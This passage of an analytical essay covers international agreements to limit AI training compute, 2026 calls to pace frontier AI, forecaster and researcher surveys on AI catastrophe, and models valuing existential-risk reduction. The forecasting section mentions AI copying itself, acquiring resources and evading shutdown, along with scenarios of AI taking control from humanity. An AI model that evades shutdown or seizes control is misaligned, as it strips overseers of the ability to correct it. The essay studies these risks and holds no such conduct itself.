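The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, but Aarne and Petrie concede that most governments would prefer defeat to extinction. If losing were worth 0.5, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. The condition also depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks a race is almost safe will find cheating more attractive than one who fears catastrophe, even if both have the same evidence.

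An agreement that only verifies what states are doing leaves them with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could set off a sudden race. Chips that enforce the rules avoid this problem, but a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions would have a big advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections. Recovery would matter a great deal over a long period, because an agreement with a 2% chance each year of a breach that ended it would have only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years.

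### How a limit wears out

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, so an agreement would probably limit the computing used to train a model. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing, and better chips make computing cheaper. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that training runs below the original limit could eventually become dangerous.

Suppose building a dangerous system takes $10 billion worth of computing today. If better algorithms halve the computing required every year, and better chips halve its price every two years, the same system will cost about $300,000 in ten years. The United States and China might still be keeping an agreement not to build such a system, but thousands of companies and criminal groups could afford to build one, and threats between governments would do little to stop them.

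A wide safety margin would help only for a while. If the limit were a hundredth of what a dangerous system required, algorithms improving at this rate would use up the margin in less than seven years. To preserve the margin, the parties would have to halve the limit every year. After twenty years, the limit would be about a million times lower and might cover ordinary computers.

Progress might not continue at its current pace. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so a limit on training would also slow the search for better methods. There must also be some minimum amount of computing that a dangerous system needs. Defences could improve in the meantime, and a limit only has to last until society can cope with the systems it prevents. A permanent limit would need either a natural floor on the computing required or rules that kept getting stricter.

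Aarne and Petrie propose that the software governing each chip expire after a fixed period, so that the participating states can change the rules by approving a new version. This solves the problem of outdated limits but makes every renewal a negotiation. If renewal needed approval from two of three powers, any two could threaten to disable the third's chips unless it made concessions. If one power could extend the old rules alone, it might secretly keep using them after agreeing to stricter ones.

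Older chips without these safeguards would also remain in use for years, and better algorithms would make each one more useful for cheating. An agreement strict enough to police every small computer would again require something close to a singleton.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Governments have not come close to an agreement of this kind, but leaders of AI companies began asking for a slowdown in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, agreed that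 the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for American laboratories to slow down voluntarily and admit independent safety auditors. Elon Musk endorsed the call, and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to admitting auditors. Amodei said the companies would at least need an exemption from competition law, since a joint slowdown might otherwise count as illegal collusion. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, replied that companies can slow down without anyone's permission and accused them of seeking protection from competitors. Both have a point, because any company can slow down alone but will lose business to those that do not.

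In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed more detailed legislation that includes outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Ten waits of 90 days would delay AI development by about two and a half years, which could be valuable if researchers used the time well, but they would not keep AI below any particular level of capability. The plan had not become law by early December.

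The US government showed little interest in slowing down. When asked about it in September, President Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that Vice President Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. The administration seems to value winning highly and consider catastrophe unlikely. A leader with those beliefs who saw even a modest chance of winning would reject an agreement, however good its inspections were.

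Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, observes that as long as China is slightly behind, Beijing sees no way to ease off without losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states in unequal positions, each choosing whether to race or pause. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could make up for unequal positions with concessions, though in their example the leader is the one that needs persuading.

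The United States and China have some basis for talks. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial published before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, notes that the two countries had already discussed AI and agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control. It calls for a binding deal on AI systems that improve themselves. The nuclear agreement was much easier to reach than such a deal would be, since neither country had to give up an advantage it wanted.

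Pacing AI development within one country could still prepare for an international agreement. Auditors who worked inside American AI laboratories would learn how to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and how developers might hide the difference. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would need the same skills, but they would work for governments with strong reasons to steal what they saw.

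## What forecasters expect, and how their questions sort the outcomes in between

The arguments about control, leverage and deterrence rarely include dates. Forecasters have given both dates and probabilities, but almost always for questions about something other than an unresolved future, so using their numbers here requires a close look at what they were asked.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

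In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

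Both groups' forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics: policymakers and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that might bring them closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's full report, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the best candidate was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or by a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Yet learning whether the finding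 had been made would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so the next few years may not settle the argument.

### From whether to when

The groups were much closer on a broader question, which asked how likely it was that any of six bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. Three were kinds of human extinction caused by AI (through deliberate misuse, by the AI's own intention, or by accident). The others were the loss of more than half the population and two ways AI could push human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

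The table shows how each group spread that risk over time. The yearly rates come from a rough calculation that treats each median as the chance that the first bad outcome falls in that period.

| Period | Concerned | Yearly rate | Sceptics | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
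| None in 1,000 years | 60% | | 70% | |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) correctly concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, but the longer period explains only part of the agreement. Even before 2100, including milder outcomes raises the sceptics' figure from 0.12% to 7.6%, and most of that increase comes from worlds where people survive but live badly. The median probability that AI will deliberately cause extinction this century was still 12% among concerned forecasters and 0.02% among sceptics. The two groups therefore disagree less about whether a disaster will happen, and more about when it would happen and what kind it would be.

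The concerned group's forecasts fit the time of perils hypothesis. If humanity gets through the next two centuries, the yearly rate falls to less than a hundredth of its starting level. The sceptics' rate rises in the next century and later falls only to about a third of its starting level. If it stayed there, one of these outcomes would be certain to happen eventually. So the sceptics, who worry less about this century, gave forecasts that look more like an unresolved future.

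### Four centuries between two dates

Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", which implies that they put the probability of displacement below 50%.

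Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Taken together, the sceptics' medians imply that people would still direct events for at least 350 years after machines became better than them at nearly all such work, while the concerned group's imply almost no such period.

The sceptics had several reasons to expect a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as has happened with driving, and robots might lag behind software. AI could also run short of useful training data, or prove too expensive to deploy widely. Some of the futures they described could stay unresolved for a long time, including civilisation collapsing and recovering, and people and AI systems gradually merging. Others, such as AI remaining an ordinary tool, might not be especially dangerous.

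If AI were equally likely to displace people every year, a median date of 2450 would mean a yearly chance of about 0.16%, and a median of 2045 about 3.2%. The chance that AI would not have displaced people after two hundred years, the length of the imagined standoff between three powers, is 72% at the first rate and about 0.2% at the second. Both figures are upper limits on the chance of an unresolved future lasting that long, because people might have secured lasting control or died out from some other cause.

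Displacement is not quite the same as a decisive outcome either. The wording would cover people who chose to hand decisions to AI advisers that served them well, and some participants did not think displacement would be bad. One sceptic raised their estimate of the risk because they feared a period, much like an unresolved future, in which AI systems had growing control over people but were not yet clearly superior. They compared this to the rivalry between a rising power and an established one. In Goldstein's bargaining model, a shift in power is dangerous for the same reason.

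### What counted as a catastrophe

For the headline forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse required either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than the ones philosophers use. It excludes a standoff that could end in war at any time and permanent rule by AI over several billion people.

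The remaining 80% in the concerned group's forecast therefore includes bad outcomes, some of them decisive. One concerned participant, for example, gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover without extinction. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

The longer list of outcomes for 2100 is better, but it sorts worlds by population and well-being, not by whether the danger is over. The well-being score is that of the median country, which was Bolivia at 5.7 in 2020–2022. A century of AI incidents and recoveries could easily leave that score between 4 and 8, while a tense standoff in a rich world might score above 8 and fall in the best category. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median sceptic gave 25.5% to the band between 4 and 8, and 20.4% to a world that develops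 powerful AI but doesn't widely deploy it. The medians for the concerned group were 10% and 4%. An unresolved future would fit most naturally into these two categories, but a safe and rather disappointing future would fit them equally well.

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, in 2022, at least separated disasters that people survive from those they do not. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Both groups evidently thought that most catastrophes would leave survivors, and so might leave open who controls the future.

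### The neutral middle of the researcher survey

In October 2023, the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents assumed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

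Answers varied widely. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In a 2019 survey with the same five categories, which Grace and colleagues cite for comparison, the median probability for "more or less neutral" was 16%.

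That 16% is not an estimate of the chance of an unresolved future. A respondent could choose "neutral" because they expected AI to change little, or because they expected enormous benefits and enormous harms to cancel out, and neither expectation implies that danger persists. Someone who did expect an unresolved future might choose any of the five answers, depending on what they expected life to be like and how long they took "the long run" to be. Over a long enough period, a constant risk of extinction makes extinction almost certain, so even a pleasant world with that risk would belong under "extremely bad".

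The survey's questions about extinction also leave it unclear how much respondents considered the time frame. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the full wordings. One random group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit, and another estimated the chance of this happening within the next 100 years. The averages were 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% for the next 100 years, and both medians were 5%. Researchers may expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century, as the concerned group did, or they may have had the same few decades in mind whichever question they were asked.

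Small changes of wording had effects at least this large. A third group considered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The expected date for full automation moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, though most groups responded at similar rates.

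### Newer panels and scenarios

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how panellists returned in 2026 to a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. A later round, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included questions about the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population, the chance of smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime, and democratic backsliding in the largest economies. These questions come closer to describing an unresolved future than a single question about extinction does. If the institute keeps asking them, it could also learn whether the same people think the danger is rising or falling.

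LEAP has already had one problem with wording. Panellists considered three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030, and the institute at first reported their answers as the probability of each. It corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that panellists had predicted what share of people would pick each scenario as the best match. The two can be very different, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election.

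Other exercises cover more kinds of danger but give little information about how long they would last. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts and found that many different AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. Written scenarios do cover time, but they tend to end with a winner. *AI 2027*, whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, culminates in superhuman agents that can take control from humanity, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Because a story needs an ending, this method may favour decisive outcomes regardless of how likely they are.

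### How good the forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's estimates of extinction risk.

Forecasters' record on AI alone is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was 20 points too low. Forecasters expected a score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but the best result was 72.6%.

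The two underestimates count slightly against the sceptics' date of 2450, since part of their case was that AI would develop slowly. But errors over a single year are weak evidence about centuries, and they don't show that the concerned group's date is right. Even if everything the sceptics expected happened five times as fast, their median would move only to about 2108, six decades after 2045. They also expected robotics, regulation and slow adoption to cause delays, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about test scores but right about those delays.

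### A question that could resolve

A forecasting question needs a date, a fixed set of answers and a way to decide which is true. To estimate the chance of an unresolved future, forecasters could divide 100% among the descriptions below of the world on 31 December 2075. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work.

| Answer | Test |
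|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are alive |
| Lasting AI dominance | AI systems direct events, and people could not take back control within fifty years |
| Secure human control | People direct events, and neither AI systems nor a rival group could overturn this within fifty years |
| Unresolved and dangerous | Powerful AI exists, none of the above is true, and the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of people in the next twenty years is at least 2% |
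| Unresolved but fairly safe | The same, with a chance below 2% |
| No powerful AI | AI has not reached the 95% level |
| None of these | Judges cannot agree, or something else has happened |

A panel of judges, chosen in advance by institutions that disagree about AI, would have to decide the tests about power by a two-thirds majority. They would use their median estimate of the danger. The 2% threshold, about 0.1% a year, is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed threshold is better than letting each forecaster decide what "serious" means.

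Judges could be mistaken, and under AI dominance they might be unable to say so. They should therefore also publish facts that outsiders can check, including whether a court or government has ordered the shutdown of a leading AI system in the past five years, whether the system stayed off, and how many states can build such systems without another state's permission. Economic growth would be a poor substitute. Of the 22 participants in the 2023 project, ten thought a year of more than 15% world growth by 2070 would be a sign of greater danger, eight of less, and four of neither.

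Forecasts for separate dates don't show how likely forecasters think a condition is to last. A forecaster who gives 40% to "unresolved and dangerous" in 2075 and 30% in 2125 could put the chance that it holds on both dates anywhere from zero to 30%. The organisers would need to ask for that joint probability. They would also need versions of the question for 2030 and 2035, so that they could score some answers while the forecasters were still alive.

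Extinction needs separate treatment because nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast. One solution is to score only the other answers, each as a share of the total probability the forecaster gave to survival. A forecaster who gave 20% to extinction and 40% to "unresolved and dangerous" would then be scored as if they had given the second answer 50%.

A single percentage can also hide how little a forecaster knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility. In its example of a die, if one side certainly has a star and three others might, the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. Similarly, if a forecaster's evidence gave 10% support to an unresolved future and 30% support against it, their belief would be 10% and their plausibility 70%. Most of the gap would be ignorance, which a single answer of 40% would hide.

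## What a future with unending risk is worth

Even if forecasters knew how long an unresolved future would last, people would still have to decide what it was worth and how much to give up to make it safer. *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the higher people think existential risk is, the less they should usually expect to gain by reducing it. The argument extends a model that *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

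### One century's safety

The model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It treats every such catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

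At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or as much as four centuries like this one. At 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century, the future is worth 9.5v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of catastrophe this century falls by fr. Avoiding a catastrophe saves the present century, worth v, and everything after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

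The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. When risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Completely removing a 20% risk this century raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v, a gain of one century. Equal reductions in percentage points are worth less when risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v.

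One century of human life is still worth a great deal. With 10 billion people alive, v is a trillion years of life, so cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth 10 billion years of life. Buying that many years at $100 each, roughly what Thorstad thinks the best global health charities achieve, would cost $1 trillion. But the model undermines the claim that even minute reductions in risk outweigh everything else. A cut of one trillionth would be worth a single year of life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

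### A danger that passes

Prevention is worth far more if the danger is temporary. In a simple version of the time of perils, the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth 10,000v, counting this century, where v is the value of one century. The chance of survival is 80%, so the future is worth 8,000v today, and removing this century's risk would add the other 2,000v. If the risk instead stayed at 20% in every century, removing this century's risk would add only v.

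The gain depends on the danger passing quickly and on later risk being very low. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the gain from removing all of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each century of the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 5 centuries | 9v | 83v | 820v |
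| 10 centuries | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 centuries | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 centuries | 1.0v | 1.0v | 1.0v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

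People would not know in advance how long the danger would last, and even a small chance of ending it greatly raises the future's expected value. Suppose risk stays at 20% a century, but after each century the survivors have a 1% chance of permanently reducing it to 0.01%. The future is then worth about 388v instead of 4v, and nearly all of that value comes from the chance of reaching safety, which is less than 4%.

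### Lowering the risk for good

If risk never falls, preventing one catastrophe only gains time until the next. People then do much better by lowering the risk in every century at once. A cut of f in all centuries is worth

(v/r) × f/(1 − f).

With a 20% risk, halving it in this century alone adds 0.5v, while halving it in every century adds 5v. The first kind of gain can never exceed v, but the second grows without limit as f approaches 1.

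Reaching a fixed level of safety is also worth more when the starting risk is higher. Cutting the risk in every century to 0.1% would add 995v if it would otherwise have stayed at 20%, and 900v if it would have stayed at 1%. But halving the risk in every century is worth only 5v at 20%, compared with 50v at 2%, so permanent danger reduces the value of proportional cuts too.

Thorstad doubts that anyone today can do much about risk in distant centuries. People might found institutions that last several hundred years, but removing all risk for ten centuries would add only 10v. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities, examines intermediate cases. Under constant risk, making a small reduction last 50 years instead of 5 multiplies its value by about 9.5, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only 1.5, because humanity is less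 likely to survive to the later years. Muñoz Morán suspects that the effects of real efforts to reduce risk rarely last longer than 50 years.

The same calculations include worlds where danger returns after a quiet period. Adding a second dangerous period to a time of perils lowers the value of a five-year reduction in risk by roughly a fifth, if every century has the same value. A relapse therefore weakens the case for prevention much less than unending danger does.

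### Centuries that grow in value

Later centuries could be worth more than this one if more people lived in them or if people had better lives. Thorstad considers several rates of growth. In the table, century n is worth v times n, n² or n³. Each figure is the gain from removing this century's risk when later centuries keep the risk shown.

| Value of century n | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
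| v | 1v | 1v | 1v |
| nv | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| n²v | 45v | 4,950v | 499,500v |
| n³v | 605v | 735,050v | about 750 million v |

Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that settled space in every direction at a steady speed. Growth raises every figure, but it raises the low-risk figures most, because a civilisation has to survive a long time to reach its most valuable centuries.

Exponential growth can remove the limit on the future's expected value. At a 20% risk per century, that value becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% better than the last, which takes growth of about 0.22% a year. Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, and a millionfold rise in income would not make people a million times better off.

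A large but limited rise in value is harder to dismiss. In an online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a reader argued that later centuries could be over a billion times as valuable as this one, because people use so little of the Sun's energy. If value rose a billionfold next century and then stopped rising, removing this century's 20% risk would add about 800 million v, even if every later century still carried a 20% risk. Thorstad replied that he had not modelled this kind of growth and invited the reader to try. The example depends on the rise coming soon, because at this level of risk humanity would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries.

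### Not knowing the long-run risk

Someone might give a 90% probability to a permanent risk of 20% a century, and 10% to a 20% risk this century followed by 0.01% in each later one. Removing this century's risk is worth v in the first case and 2,000v in the second, so the expected gain is

0.9 × v + 0.1 × 2,000v = 200.9v.

The low-risk case has a one in ten probability but accounts for more than 99% of the total. It would still add the equivalent of a century if its probability were one in 2,000.

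Averaging the two risks before calculating the value gives a much lower answer. The average long-run risk is about 18% a century, at which removing this century's risk would add only 1.1v. Averaging first is a mistake because value depends on 1/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. People who are unsure about the risk should calculate the value in each case and then average the values.

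Humanity is much more likely to last ten centuries in the low-risk case, so people alive then should raise their probability of that case from 10% to 45%, and to 88% after twenty centuries. Survivors would therefore expect less and less danger, even though the true risk in each case had not changed since the second century.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about the rates economists use. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which leaves about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the yearly risk is at most 0.01%. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%.

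### How unlikely is too unlikely

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) uses this arithmetic to object more generally to Thorstad. One credible scenario with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, even at a probability of 1%, unless an equally large danger cancels it. Thorstad called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. Chappell answers that they don't need to be conclusive, and that the hypothesis would be irrelevant only if its probability were vanishingly small.

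Thorstad calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He argues that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time, and that most such scenarios deserve almost no probability. The time of perils also combines several strong claims, namely that risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth of its present level or less, and will then stay that low for a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

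He adds that longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, use the same argument for one doubtful assumption after another. If three independent assumptions each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million. In the comments, Chappell replies that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that scenarios like Carol's are far less credible than a time of perils.

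Chappell is right that "inconclusive" is not enough to show that the stakes are low, and Thorstad is right that a probability needs reasons behind it. If the low-risk case worked out above had a one in 100,000 chance of being true, it would add only 0.02v. But the claims Thorstad lists go beyond what a valuable future requires. A reader of Chappell's essay first argued against it, then calculated that the expected value is unlimited even if the risk in century n falls only as 1/n.

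Extinction is still eventually certain on that path. If the risk is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second and 20%/n in century n, humanity has about a 5% chance of lasting a million centuries. Yet those million centuries have an expected value of about 68,000v, and the total keeps growing as later centuries are added. A future can therefore be certain to end in catastrophe and still be worth more than any fixed number of centuries. Its value depends on how slowly the chance of survival shrinks. A slow decline in risk may also be easier to believe than a sudden drop.

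*High Risk, Low Reward* also leaves out the possibility that AI might bring risk under control, which is one of the main reasons people give for expecting risk to fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% to 10% chance that something, perhaps a benevolent AI with no rivals, will ensure humanity's long-term survival, which would be a decisive outcome. If most of the chance of reaching low risk comes from outcomes like this, the value of surviving an unresolved period lies largely in the chance that one will follow.

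### Thorstad's corrections to earlier estimates

Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom had calculated that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering existential risk by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives on average. This assumes that humanity, if saved, survives for a billion years. At a constant risk, humanity would have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk were below about two in a million per century, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of a 20% risk.

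Toby Ord, in comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replied that whoever prevents a catastrophe today does not also have to bring about the later fall in risk. Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance that risk will fall anyway. Ord noted that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low risks do occur. The example is weaker than it looks, because nautiluses cannot build the kinds of weapons that make people worry about humanity's survival.

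Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risks by 1%. One of their models put its cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad objects that other dangers might kill the people it saved. If the total risk is 20% a century and the benefit is limited to this century, he puts the cost at $35,000 to $100,000. With a total risk of 1%, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000, still well above his $100 benchmark for global health.

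Ord thinks the original assumption that humanity might last a million years is reasonable as an average. A one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would be enough to justify it. Both sets of figures are correct given their assumptions, so the disagreement is again about the chance that risk falls.

Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population, which many estimates assume will stay close to what Earth, or even the galaxy, could support. But if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people may ever be born. The value of a century would then shrink even if humanity never died out. Ord replies that adding such cases would barely change the average, because the largest futures dominate it. He suggests that critics instead ask whether people should rely on averages that depend so heavily on unlikely outcomes.

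Ord and Thorstad agree on more than their dispute suggests. Ord had already written in *The Precipice* that high continuing risk makes reducing risk in a single period less valuable, and he accepts that the benefit then falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". He also praised Thorstad's point that generations must cooperate to keep risk down. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 others would have to run none to bring the average to one in a million. Ord proposes writing his risk budget into a constitution for humanity, but in an unresolved future no authority could guarantee that later generations would honour it.

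### What the model leaves out

The model counts only extinction and leaves out the smaller disasters that would be common in an unresolved future. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who question the assumption that population always recovers from such disasters. If each century's disasters removed 10% of the value of every century from then on, a future with a 0.01% risk of extinction per century would be worth about 9v instead of 9,999v.

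Measures that reduce risk can also make life worse. A police state that permanently halved a 20% risk per century would raise the expected number of future centuries from four to nine. It would still be a net loss if life under it were less than 44% as good, since nine such centuries would be worth less than four ordinary ones. The model includes this loss only if v is changed along with r.

The model also doesn't allow for centuries that are worse than nothing. Muñoz Morán lists futures with negative value as a subject for later work. If a cruel regime or widespread suffering made every century worth −v, the time of perils would be worth −8,000v, and removing this century's risk would make the future worse by another 2,000v. If there were a 60% chance that all centuries are worth v and a 40% chance that all are worth −v, every gain calculated here would shrink to a fifth. At even odds, preventing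 extinction would have no expected value in this model, however long humanity survived.

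## Whether such a future counts as good, bad or neither

Two people could agree about how long an unresolved future would last and how valuable each century would be, and still disagree about whether that future was good overall. One might call it an existential catastrophe because humanity never reaches safety, while the other might answer that people are still alive and can still change course.

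### Whether humanity would have lost its potential

Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by what happens to humanity's potential. In an unresolved future people might still make the world safe, so their potential seems intact. Ord distinguishes preserving that potential, by surviving immediate dangers, from protecting it, by building lasting safeguards. People in the century of AI incidents and recoveries would preserve their potential without ever protecting it. *What is existential security* quotes Ord calling futures "unsustainable" if their accumulated risk climbs towards 100%. In such a future, catastrophe is coming but has not yet happened.

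The opposing argument is that a remote chance of escape is worth little. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If "potential" means the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of its potential. Greaves rejects that definition, partly because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, and counts the dictatorship as a catastrophe. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord also counts cases where a remote chance of recovery remains. An unresolved future with equally poor prospects of becoming safe should also count as a catastrophe, even if life in it is much more pleasant than under the dictatorship.

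Greaves would measure potential by expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold.

Thorstad's value model illustrates this for an unresolved future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% a century, and after each century the survivors have some chance of permanently cutting that risk to 0.01% a century. As before, v is the value of one century.

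| Chance of reaching safety, per century | Chance of ever reaching it | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 1,612v |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 205v |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 38v |
| None | None | 19v |

An event that closed the only route to safety would reduce the value of the first world from 1,612v to 19v, a loss of almost 99%. It would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and daily life went on as before. People might not notice it. Greaves describes subjects who keep hoping to overthrow a dictatorship after its rulers have secretly made it permanent. The catastrophe happens when the rulers do this, even though the subjects discover it only later.

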